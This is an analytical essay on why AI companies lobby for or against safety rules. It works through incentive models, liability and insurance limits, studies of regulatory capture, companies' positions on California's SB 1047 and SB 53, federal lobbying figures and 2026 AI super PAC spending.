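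Each group supplies something the other lacks. The bootleggers have money at stake, which gives them a reason to spend it on politicians. The Baptists give politicians a public justification for the rule and later check that officials enforce it. With support from both, a politician can back the rule at less risk, so Yandle's theory predicts more regulation than either group could obtain alone.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes strict AI rules, casts AI safety campaigners as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. It accepts that many campaigners are sincere and that some companies share their concerns, but argues that competition gives companies a reason to want strict rules. Leadership in AI has shifted among five or six companies, with about ten more close behind, and prices for models of a given quality have fallen by about 80% since 2023. A company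 under that pressure might want the government to hold its competitors back.

This shows that an incentive exists, but not that any developer acted on it. With five or six leading developers, each would also gain less from excluding one more competitor than the single incumbent in the example would. When companies ally with campaigners, outsiders can't tell from the alliance itself whether the companies are cynical or sincere.

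The theory is more useful for examining the details of a rule, where the two groups' interests differ. Safety campaigners should want duties that reduce danger, whoever has to carry them out, while a self-interested incumbent should want duties that are expensive for newcomers and cheap for itself, even if they do little for safety. For example, both might support a mandatory test, but only the campaigners would want the government to provide it free to start-ups.

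A new rule can also create its own "bootleggers", groups that support a rule because they profit from it. Peltzman uses the term "reverse capture" for cases where regulation creates an industry, as happened with biofuels. Firms that sell audits to AI developers will have a financial interest in keeping the Illinois mandate and extending it to other states, whether or not developers support it.

### When training costs already keep newcomers out

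Some people doubt that rules affect competition much, because training a frontier model is already too expensive for nearly everyone. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and warned in 2024 that only the best-funded organisations would be able to keep up. According to Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, the most expensive run now costs about ten times what GPT-4's did in 2023.

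If the objection is right, it does more than make the rule unimportant. It removes the incumbent's reason to support it. In the two-firm example, the rule pays only when the entrant could just afford to enter without it:

| Entrant's own fixed cost | Incumbent's profit without the rule | Incumbent's profit if both must comply | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (enters either way) | 100 | 70 | −30 |
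| 80 (enters only without the rule) | 100 | 195 | +95 |
| 110 (stays out either way) | 225 | 195 | −30 |

A developer that believes its spending on chips already protects it from competitors should therefore oppose a costly rule, unless it has some other reason to want one.

But catching up costs less than being first. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of models it released. Most of the rest went to experiments and other research. A competitor that learns from the leaders which methods work can skip many of those experiments and get similar results for a fraction of the cost. The R Street Institute points to DeepSeek's R1 model, released in January 2025, as evidence that newcomers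 can still challenge the leaders.

An established developer has most reason to fear followers like this, but current American laws are poorly suited to stopping them. A company that copies the leaders cheaply is likely to use less computing power, so its models may stay below the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. To burden such companies, a developer would have to persuade legislators to lower that threshold or to regulate models by what they can do, which could also restrict open-weight releases. The present laws are more likely to affect a well-funded start-up whose revenue is approaching $500 million. That start-up has already paid for its models, so it will probably comply and keep competing, like the rival that had spent its 80.

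## When weak rules or none pay developers

In the two-firm example, a costly safety rule paid the incumbent only when it kept a rival out. A rule that keeps nobody out is just an expense for the developer, and much of its benefit may go to people who don't do business with it. If an AI agent shuts down a hospital's computers, the patients suffer even if they have never been the developer's customers. Their loss is an externality, a harm that a firm's activity causes to people outside the transaction. A developer that cares only about profit will ignore that loss unless someone makes it pay.

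### How much safety a developer would buy

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $20 billion of harm, and a $50 million safety measure would halve that chance. The measure would prevent an expected $100 million of harm (0.005 × $20 billion), a net gain to society of $50 million. But the developer expects to bear only 30% of any harm, through damages, lost customers and its own repairs. The measure would save it an expected $30 million and cost it $50 million, so it will not adopt the measure voluntarily. A rule requiring the measure would leave the developer $20 million worse off, so it would pay up to that amount to block the rule. If it succeeds, everyone else bears $70 million more in expected harm than they would under the rule.

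A profit-seeking developer adopts a safety measure voluntarily only when

**share of the harm it bears × expected harm prevented ≥ cost of the measure**

In the example, its share would have to be at least 50%. The share may be lower partly because harm can be hard to measure and to trace to a particular model, as Guerreiro and colleagues point out, so victims may never recover their losses.

Another reason is that a company cannot pay out more than it has. A developer with $6 billion of assets bears at most 30% of a $20 billion harm, even if a court holds it liable for all of it. If the harm were $200 billion, the same measure would be worth $1 billion to society but still only $30 million to the developer. In an extension of their model, Guerreiro and colleagues cap what a developer can owe at its sales revenue. Charging the developer after harm happens then no longer produces the best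 outcome, because the developer ignores damage above the cap, but mandatory testing followed by approval still works.

Customers give developers some reason to invest in safety when rules don't. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a 2026 paper, models a provider that sells model access to firms further down the supply chain. It assumes that those firms bear costs when the model is unsafe, so they will pay more for a safer one. It finds that competition among them generally raises the provider's spending on safety. But customers pay extra only to avoid harm that costs them something. Guerreiro and colleagues add that customers may not notice when a product harms them, for example by weakening their memory or exploiting their lack of self-control. They then keep paying full price, and the developer has even less reason to hold the product back.

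### Which developers could pay for a disaster

Trout's *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) asked which AI companies could survive a sudden $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon almost certainly could, because each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Their annualised revenues were about $30 million and $100 million, and much of their value lay in software and staff, which victims cannot easily seize. OpenAI and Anthropic fell in between, because their survival would depend on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. These judgements rest on 2025 figures, and start-ups' finances change quickly.

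Limited assets therefore weaken the incentive most for smaller developers. The share of harm that the largest developers bear depends more on what courts would make them pay. Insurance currently does little to change this. Trout expects existing policies to exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, which leaves the economy largely uninsured against an AI catastrophe.

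Trout had previously argued that limited assets were the main reason AI companies would take too little care, and was surprised to conclude that competition probably matters more. Part of the argument is a thought experiment in which OpenAI and xAI have to hold $20 billion in cash in case of an accident. Trout thinks Sam Altman and Elon Musk would not run the companies very differently. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks and recommends compulsory insurance for catastrophes, although the company did not fund the research.

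### What a month's delay costs

Safety work takes time as well as money, and a developer competing for customers can lose profit if it releases a model late. Suppose the $50 million measure also delays the model by a month, which costs the developer $80 million in profit. Competitors that serve its customers during the delay earn $70 million of that, and nobody earns the other $10 million. With the delay, a rule that applied only to this developer would leave it $100 million worse off instead of $20 million. Society would still gain $40 million, leaving aside what customers lose by waiting.

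If the rule delayed every developer by a month, none would lose business to another, and this developer's stake would fall to about $30 million. A developer in a race therefore has the most reason to fight rules that do not bind its closest competitors, such as a national rule when those competitors are abroad. Delay costs a developer even more if customers tend to stay with the first good model they try, because a month's lead then brings in years of sales.

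Investors are betting on sales of that kind. By Trout's estimate, OpenAI's $300 billion valuation in March 2025 was about 75 times its previous year's revenue. A start-up that spends far more than it earns also has to keep growing to attract its next investors. For its managers, falling behind may be a more immediate threat than an accident that will probably never happen.

Competition does encourage some kinds of safety work. A company that stopped its models from inventing facts would win customers, so developers work hard on that problem. Trout argues that they neglect rare catastrophes, because preventing an event that customers have never seen brings in little business. Suggestive evidence includes press reports that leading companies rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them after release, and OpenAI's decision to disband the team that worked on controlling future superhuman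 systems. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% said that safety research should have a higher priority than it did, but the survey does not show that competition is the reason it didn't.

### The forms weak rules take

A developer can avoid the $50 million measure without defeating the whole law if one gap exempts its own model.

Federal pre-emption creates such a gap if Congress overrides state laws without putting anything comparable in their place. Two drafts from 2026 would each have offered some replacement. A bipartisan House draft would ban state laws about AI development for three years and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. A safety group objected that it did too little, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state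 laws* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators wanted to combine pre-emption with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. That power would go further than California's disclosure rules. A company's support for pre-emption alone is therefore poor evidence of whether it wants weak rules, and its position on the replacement is better evidence.

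A narrow definition can make a strict-sounding duty apply to very little. Under California's SB 53, for example, developers must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone. Similarly, if the European Union raised its threshold for the stricter duties from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, a developer whose model took 3 × 10²⁵ to train would escape them. A higher threshold helps only developers that can stay below it, and a legislature may have good reasons to spare them. A company far above any plausible threshold gains more from a narrow definition.

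Legislators can also put the duties on deployers, the businesses that adapt a general-purpose model for a particular use such as medical advice, because much of the danger depends on the use. A weak rule that binds only deployers can make the final product less safe, as Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their model, a developer first brings its technology to some level of safety, and a deployer then improves it further. The two share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product.

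Suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 4, the two firms split it equally, and each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each adds one unit and earns 3. Now suppose the law requires the deployer to sell a product with a safety level of at least 1.9. The developer can stop spending on safety altogether, because the deployer has to make up the difference:

| Minimum safety level required | Safety added by developer | Safety added by deployer | Final safety | Developer's profit | Deployer's profit |
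|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1.9 from the deployer | 0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 0.19 |
| 2.2 from the deployer | about 0.1 | about 2.1 | 2.2 | about 4.4 | about 0 |
| 1.2 from the developer, 2.4 from the deployer | 1.2 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.36 | 3.36 |

The weak rule lowers safety from 2 to 1.9 and raises the developer's profit. A stricter rule for deployers improves safety, but the developer does only enough safety work to keep the deployer in business. When the law binds both firms, safety rises to 2.4 and both earn more than they did without regulation, because each can rely on the other to contribute. The developer would still prefer either of the rules that bind only the deployer. These results depend on customers paying more for safety. They also assume a fixed split of revenue. In Laufer and colleagues' full model, the firms bargain over the split, and a deployer facing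 heavy obligations could demand a larger share.

Voluntary commitments put duties on the developer but let it withdraw. A developer that had promised to adopt the $50 million measure would save $20 million by breaking its promise, so it would keep it only if the damage to its reputation would otherwise be at least that large. Its reputation would suffer only if outsiders noticed, and Zhu's study of revised safety frameworks suggests that they often would not.

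Weak enforcement can make a legal duty close to voluntary. If a required measure costs $20 million and a developer has a 10% chance of being caught without it, the penalty has to exceed $200 million before complying becomes cheaper. A company can therefore gain as much from a small penalty or an understaffed agency as from a weak statute. Enforcement can also fail without any lobbying. Discussing racially targeted housing advertisements on Facebook, one expert told Wei and colleagues that technology companies had been able to break some rules for as long as ten years because officials did not understand what was happening and lacked the capacity to act.

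A limit on liability makes all these gaps more valuable to developers. Illinois Senate Bill 3444, introduced in February 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" caused by their models, according to PPC Land. The protection would apply only if the developer had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. OpenAI backed the bill, as Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*. Experts told Fortune (2026) that the bill was unlikely to pass. Illinois later enacted a frontier safety law that requires annual outside audits.

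Suppose a shield like this cut the developer's share of the harm in the example from 30% to 5%. The developer's expected losses without the safety measure would fall from $60 million to $10 million, so it would pay up to $50 million for the shield. The measure would then save the developer only $5 million, so it would pay up to $45 million, instead of $20 million, to block a rule requiring the measure. A legislature that limits liability therefore needs stronger safety rules to get the same level of care, but also gives developers more reason to oppose those rules.

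### What experts and news reports say about capture

Two studies have looked for signs that AI companies seek weak rules. Wei and colleagues asked people who follow AI policy closely, and Birhane and colleagues examined news coverage.

Wei and colleagues chose interviewees for expertise and availability, finding them through relevant institutions, lists of experts, web searches and referrals. Of the 17 interviews, two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and researchers, six with people at American think tanks, advocacy groups or foundations, and four with European or British experts. They sought a range of political views among people outside the AI developers. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The interviewer showed the experts a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two members of the team then coded the transcripts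 independently.

Most of the experts feared weak rules or none, and most did not think industry had already captured American policy. Only three discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those doubted it was happening. One, an economist, said the idea of keeping newcomers out through regulation "just simply doesn't apply" when a training run costs a billion dollars. This matches the earlier finding that paperwork and testing cost little compared with the model itself.

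Experts in 15 interviews said that companies exert influence through agenda-setting, which means shaping the problems and solutions that officials consider. For example, companies told policymakers that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China, or steered them towards regulating particular uses of AI instead of the underlying models. Experts mentioned direct advocacy, such as private meetings, in 13 interviews, influence over academic research in ten, and selective release of information in nine. A congressional staffer said that trade associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI. A company can therefore endorse a law in public while an association it helps to fund opposes it. Wei and colleagues also cite reports that many companies were much less supportive of regulation in private than in public.

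The sample was small and not random, so 15 mentions out of 17 is not a reliable estimate of the share of all AI policy experts who would agree. The table of mechanisms may have prompted some answers. The study also predates the American frontier laws, and it covered only harmful corporate influence, not cases where industry improved a policy.

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used a larger body of more recent evidence. They listed 27 "mechanisms of capture", from lobbying and political donations to breaking existing laws and exaggerating what AI can do. They then read 100 news articles and recorded each mechanism they found.

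Birhane and colleagues drew 25 of the articles at random from about 100 they had collected for their relevance to AI regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports published between October 2023 and March 2025, around the negotiations over the EU's AI Act and three international AI summits. A search for these events produced 24,629 results. Limiting these to Reuters articles with relevant words in the title left 683. The team judged 181 of those suitable and sampled 75, replacing duplicates and any that turned out not to cover regulation.

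Birhane and colleagues found 249 instances, 79 in the first set and 170 in the second. Only 11 articles, all from Reuters, contained none. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate or research, and violations or contentious interpretations of existing laws. In 49 articles, someone also made an argument that the researchers classed as a justification for capture. The most frequent were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is red tape (15).

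The results depended heavily on how the team chose the articles. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set but only 3% of the Reuters reports, and officials moving to or from industry appeared in 24% and 5%. The Reuters figures are closer to what an ordinary news reader would see, but much lobbying happens in private and is never reported. The categories were also hard to apply. Two people read each article, and at first they recorded all the same mechanisms in 21 of the 100, some but not all of the same ones in 44, and none in common in 35. They discussed their differences and dropped any instance they could not agree on.

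The 249 instances therefore cannot all be counted as regulatory capture, because a company that exaggerates its product or sponsors a conference may change no policy. Birhane and colleagues state that their results cannot show whether the mechanisms affected regulation, but they also urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, a stronger warning than the counts can support.

Together, the two studies make it plausible that companies work to weaken AI rules, and they describe how. Neither shows that corporate influence changed an outcome. To show that, a researcher would have to trace one provision through successive drafts, find out who asked for each change and when, and compare the bill with similar ones on which the companies did not lobby.

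### When lighter rules are better for the public

Birhane and colleagues classed the claim that regulation stifles innovation as a justification for capture without testing whether it was true in each case. Sometimes it will be true. Suppose the $50 million measure also delayed a useful model, costing customers $60 million. The rule would then cost $110 million to prevent $100 million of harm, and a developer that blocked it would help the public. But the developer would be at least $20 million better off without the rule in either case, so an observer could not tell from its eagerness to block the rule whether the rule was worth its cost.

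A strict regulator can also serve private interests outside the AI industry. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) argues against a centralised government regulator partly because AI threatens the income of many established groups, including lawyers, media companies, universities and healthcare providers. These groups would have reasons to influence the regulator. A rule that kept AI out of legal work, for example, might do more to protect lawyers' fees than their clients. This is a good reason to be suspicious of rules that keep AI out of a profession, but a weaker argument against rules on catastrophic risk, because those groups have little to gain from such rules.

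Economists disagree about whether caution or speed is better when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. Guerreiro and colleagues contrast two models from 2024. In one, by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, society learns about the risk of disaster over time, so waiting is worthwhile. In the other, by Joshua Gans, society learns by using the technology, which can justify adopting it faster as long as society can later reverse that decision. Altman has argued similarly that the way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". The argument is strongest for mistakes a company can reverse, such as releasing a chatbot that gives bad advice, and weaker for those it can't, such as releasing a model that helps someone make a pathogen.

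Evidence about delay would help show whether a weak rule is usefully flexible or harmful. If a rule holds back innovation, the developers it covers should release models later, or offer fewer features, than similar developers it does not cover. The state laws allow this comparison because their more expensive duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. If developers just above that line spent more on safety and released models as quickly as those just below it, the objection that the rules hold back innovation would look weak. But few companies are near the line, and those above it differ in other ways, so the comparison might take years to become informative.

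A developer's response to alternative rules can provide evidence sooner. If it objects to testing before release only because of the delay, it should be more willing to accept liability for harm afterwards, which would not delay the product. If it opposes both, it is asking for other people to bear more of the cost of harm. It might still have an honest reason, such as fearing that courts would blame it for harm its customers caused. But it should then be able to name a rule that would make it pay for harm it causes itself.

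## Why AI companies want different rules from one another

A rule can raise one AI company's profits and lower another's because they earn money in different ways. Suppose a rule makes AI models scarcer. The price of a unit of AI use rises from $10 to $11, and customers buy 90 units instead of 100. Each unit needs $4 of computing, which the developer rents. The developer's profit rises from $600 (100 × $6) to $630 (90 × $7), but the computing supplier's sales fall from $400 to $360. A start-up that builds the model into its own product and charges $13 a unit now keeps $2 on each instead of $3. A platform that owns both the model and the computers takes in $990 instead of $1,000, which leaves the stand-alone developer as the only one with a reason to want this rule.

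### What each business model predicts

The table applies the same reasoning to the main kinds of company, assuming that each cares only about profit.

| Kind of firm | Main source of revenue | Rules that help | Rules that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed-model developers (OpenAI, Anthropic) | Subscriptions and charges for use | Duties they already meet and rivals do not; limits on chip sales to foreign rivals | Approval delays; liability for customers' misuse; forced withdrawal of a model |
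| Platforms (Google, Microsoft, Amazon) | Cloud rental, advertising, existing software | Faster permits for data centres; fixed compliance costs that smaller rivals also have to pay | Duties to vet cloud customers; limits on bundling AI with other products |
| Chipmakers (Nvidia) | Sales of chips | Anything that increases the building of data centres | Export controls; rules that discourage large training runs |
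| Venture investors | Selling their stakes in companies that have grown | Exemptions for small firms; a single national rulebook | Costs that fall on a company before it has revenue; limits on takeovers |
| Start-ups that build on others' models | The margin between their own price and the model's cost | Duties on the original developer; a wide choice of models | Duties on deployers; rules that make developers withdraw open-weight models |

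Start-ups that build on other companies' AI models stand to lose more from a rule that drives model developers out of the market than from one that only raises developers' compliance costs. Suppose a start-up sells a legal research tool for $100 a month and pays $40 of that to a model developer. If a safety rule raised the developer's costs by 1% and the developer passed on the full increase, the start-up would lose 40 cents a month. If the rule drove several developers out of the market and the fee rose to $55, the start-up would lose $15 a month.

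Many companies fit more than one row of the table. Google sells access to a leading model, rents out computing and earns most of its money from advertising, so its interests are harder to predict than Nvidia's. Nearly all the companies in the table share an interest in having one national rulebook. A company that sells across the United States should prefer that to fifty state rulebooks, unless the state rules hurt its rivals more than they hurt the company itself.

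### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 is a good test of these predictions because many companies put their views on it in writing within a few weeks. The bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have imposed safety duties on developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train.

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* found that none of the largest companies had publicly supported the bill, even though the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) argued in a letter of 2 August that it would favour them. The firm said that they had "armies of lawyers" to handle compliance, while start-ups would have to hire expensive outside counsel. Google opposed the bill unless legislators amended it, and told them that it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon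 Valley is trying so hard to kill this AI bill* (2024). OpenAI (2024) wrote on 21 August that it opposed the bill because the federal government should regulate frontier models, not "a patchwork of state laws".

Their opposition fits the two-firm example in which the entrant is exempt. A rule that applies mainly to the leading companies raises their costs without keeping new competitors out of the market.

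Anthropic is an exception to the table's prediction that closed-model developers would oppose the bill. On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It expected the bill to affect large developers like itself "while largely exempting smaller players". Anthropic may have had a self-interested reason to favor the bill, since it already had the kind of safety plan that the bill required, but Google and OpenAI, which Anthropic said had similar plans, both opposed it. Something else must explain the difference, such as the beliefs of Anthropic's leaders about catastrophic risk or the value of a reputation for safety.

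Anthropic's behavior on the details fit the table's predictions better. It had offered its support only if legislators amended the bill, and Senator Wiener accepted what he called "a number of very reasonable amendments", according to Platformer's *California's controversial AI bill is on the verge of becoming law*. In its August letter, Anthropic still objected to enforcement before harm occurred, short deadlines for reporting incidents, and broad whistleblower protections. Changing these provisions would have made the law less burdensome for Anthropic. It also argued that flexible rules would serve the public interest because nobody yet knew which safety practices worked best.

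Start-ups opposed the bill even though its threshold would have exempted most of them. More than 130 founders signed a letter against it, and NVCA (2024), the trade association for venture investors, opposed it too. Andreessen Horowitz argued that the exemption would protect fewer start-ups than it seemed to, because the duties would also apply to companies that modified a covered model and because some start-ups already spent more than $100 million on training.

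The start-ups worried more about an indirect effect. Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* reported that they feared Meta would stop releasing open-weight models to avoid liability for what other people did with them. Many start-ups use these models because they cannot afford to train their own, according to Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models*. The table predicts this concern about suppliers.

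Andreessen Horowitz had mixed interests. It owned a stake in OpenAI, as Transformer noted, so it would have benefited from any protection the bill gave to established developers. It also managed investments in nearly 100 AI firms. Its opposition to the bill suggests that it either expected the bill to give OpenAI little protection or had more to lose on the rest of its portfolio.

### SB 53, pre-emption and chip exports

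Anthropic was the only major AI developer to support SB 53 in 2025, according to Nolan (2025) in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*. The others had less reason to fight SB 53 than SB 1047, since SB 53 mostly required them to publish plans that many already had. OpenAI only asked California not to duplicate other governments' rules.

The clearest departure from the table concerns federal pre-emption. The major AI companies favour a federal standard over separate state rules, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI lobbying soars in Washington among big firms and upstarts*. In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing their own AI laws, but dropped the measure at the last minute. Anthropic repeatedly opposed the ban, although it sells its models in every state.

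Anthropic's opposition to the ten-year ban on state AI laws makes more commercial sense if it expected Congress not to replace those laws, because they would then be the only rules binding its rivals. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused the company of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, replied that people were making inaccurate claims about its policies. A company that sincerely feared catastrophe would also have opposed the ban, so Anthropic's opposition does not show whether Sacks or Amodei was right.

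Companies have acted on chip exports much as the table predicts. Amodei has urged stricter controls on sales to China, which would slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors and take customers away from Nvidia. *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying* reports that Nvidia spent $4.9 million on lobbying in 2025, seven times as much as in 2024, and links the industry's spending to the White House's reversal of a ban on selling advanced chips to China. The link is plausible, but the timing alone does not show that the lobbying caused the reversal.

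OpenAI opposed SB 1047 on the grounds that the federal government should set the rules, but it has since backed several California safety bills and the Illinois bill to limit developers' liability. It seems to judge each bill by its contents more than by which government proposes it.

### Free-riding and special treatment

When several companies want the same rule repealed, each would like to free-ride on the others' spending, as Olson described. Suppose the rule costs each of six developers $100 million, and a $6 million campaign would raise the chance of repeal by five percentage points. No developer will run the campaign alone, because it would expect to gain only $5 million itself.

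Now suppose one developer asks for an exemption only for itself. It would save the same $100 million and also win $60 million of business from rivals that still had to comply. A $6 million campaign with the same effect on the odds would bring it an expected $8 million, so it will go ahead alone. Its rivals can't free-ride, because the exemption doesn't cover them. Each of the five would lose $12 million if the campaign succeeded, but the campaign costs each of them only $0.6 million in expectation, so none has much reason to pay to oppose it.

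Legislatures seldom exempt a company by name, but they can get much the same effect with a threshold or definition that only one or two companies fall outside. Officials in the executive branch can deal with companies individually. In a July 2026 article that Al Bayan carried in Arabic, the Financial Times quoted the policy analyst Gregory Allen as saying that American AI policy, when anyone writes it down, comes as letters to single companies instead of rules for all. The order that took Anthropic's models off the market was a decision of this kind. When officials make decisions company by company, each developer has a strong reason to build relationships with them on its own behalf. Nvidia is in a similar position even under general rules, because it sells so many of the advanced chips that a rule on exporting them is nearly a rule about Nvidia alone.

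Trade associations reduce free-riding by collecting dues. According to Olson, companies pay them because associations also provide members-only benefits, such as early news of bills and introductions to officials. Associations can also take unpopular positions without naming individual members. During the fight over SB 1047, Transformer found that Apple, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic were all either lobbying against the bill or members of associations that were. Anthropic's later letter shows that a member may not agree with its association.

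An association also has to find a position its members can share, which is probably easier when it is opposing a bill. Companies that disagree about which safety duties would be reasonable can still agree that a particular bill is unreasonable. The California Chamber of Commerce (2024), writing for a coalition, called efforts to promote AI safety "critical" and asked Newsom to veto SB 1047. A congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that associations lobbied against almost any regulation of general-purpose AI, and the need for a shared position may be part of the reason.

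A large investor can also overcome free-riding. Andreessen Horowitz owns part of many AI companies, so it shares in the benefit each one gets from a general rule. It may therefore find pre-emption worth paying for even if none of those companies would pay for it alone.

### Lobbying in Washington

OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. That was 23% more than in the previous quarter and 61% more than a year earlier. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

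The platforms spend more on lobbying. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. In 2025 it spent $26.3 million, ahead of Amazon with $17.9 million, Alphabet with $13.1 million and Microsoft with $9.4 million. These totals overstate what the platforms spend on AI, because they also lobby about other issues, such as taxes, privacy and competition law. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* found that lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

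Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown especially fast. It spent $3.53 million in the first half of 2026, about three times as much as a year earlier, while OpenAI spent $2.22 million, the Financial Times reported. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent more than Nvidia in the second quarter. Anthropic lobbied on export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, among other subjects, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). The size of a company's lobbying budget is therefore weak evidence of whether it wants stricter or weaker rules.

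### Rival committees in the 2026 elections

The companies' disagreements became public in the November 2026 congressional elections, when two networks of super PACs backed opposite approaches to AI. Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national rulebook that overrides state laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic has given $40 million to a nonprofit linked to Public First (Gage 2026, *The AI factions*). Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections (Sledge 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*),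 but a restricted gift can free other money for campaigning. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First network.

They spent most of their money on primaries, and more on June's Democratic primary for New York's 12th district than on any other race. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future may still have gained something if other legislators became more reluctant to sponsor bills like the RAISE Act.

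In the general election, Leading the Future entered three competitive races and lost them all. The largest was the Senate race in South Carolina, where it spent $4.8 million on the Republican Darline Graham. The Democrats Public First backed won, including Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, but most of the Republicans it backed lost.

Party probably affected the results more than AI money did. Democrats gained more than 40 seats in the House, and in Florida's 25th district a Democrat supported by Leading the Future beat a Republican supported by Public First. Win rates are also a poor guide to the money's effect, because a committee can improve its record by giving to candidates who are certain to win. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) found that candidates backed by the main cryptocurrency super PAC won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but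 only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also spent most of its general-election money on safe seats.

White's tracker recorded $79 million of spending by AI super PACs, while Gage counted $72.3 million. By Gage's count, groups that want stronger rules spent $44.4 million and groups that want lighter ones spent $27.9 million. Some of the $44.4 million came from groups that draw on unions and technology workers instead of AI companies. Gage's figures contradict Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety and told the Project On Government Oversight that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation".

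### Why companies worth so much spend so little

OpenAI and Anthropic are each worth close to $1 trillion, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Anthropic spent less than 0.0004% of its value on lobbying in the first half of 2026. If a rule would reduce Anthropic's value by 1%, or $10 billion, a $10 million campaign would pay for itself by making the rule a tenth of a percentage point less likely. The economist Gordon Tullock drew attention in 1972 to the puzzle that companies appear to have far more at stake in government decisions than they spend on influencing them.

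Federal lobbying reports leave out a lot, which partly explains why reported spending is so low. They omit political donations, lobbying in state capitals and grants to researchers. The Campaign Legal Center found that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and political nonprofits before the 2026 elections. But even $180 million is about 0.01% of the two companies' combined value, so the spending still looks small.

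Another possibility is that extra money achieves very little. Leading the Future's results fit this explanation, and it finished the elections with more than $20 million unspent. In October, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Sledge reported that by late October only 5% of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Sledge's sources thought the committees had realised how unpopular AI had become. This explanation accounts for the companies' caution about elections better than for their lobbying, which kept growing. A legislator who would be embarrassed by an AI company's advertisements may still welcome its advice on a technical bill.

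The opposite explanation is that companies don't need to spend much to gain influence. Officials already want their expertise and investment, so a small team of lobbyists may get a company most of what it could hope for. Amba Kak, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told the Financial Times that the quarter had been good for companies because, although they had failed to block state laws, little else had changed in legislation. But Congress often fails to pass bills even without lobbying, so inaction is weak evidence that the lobbying worked.

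A political committee with a large reserve can also influence legislators without spending it. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency committees' power comes from lawmakers' fear of them. Leading the Future started with about $100 million and may have hoped for the same effect. Its defeats in November probably made lawmakers fear it less.

Some donors may not expect a return. In 2003 the political scientists Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued that most American campaign contributions are a form of political participation by people who care about the result. Andreessen, Horowitz, Brockman and Amodei all gave their own money, and they hold strong views about AI, though their fortunes also depend on it. If they gave out of conviction, the size of their gifts does not measure what AI rules are worth to their companies.

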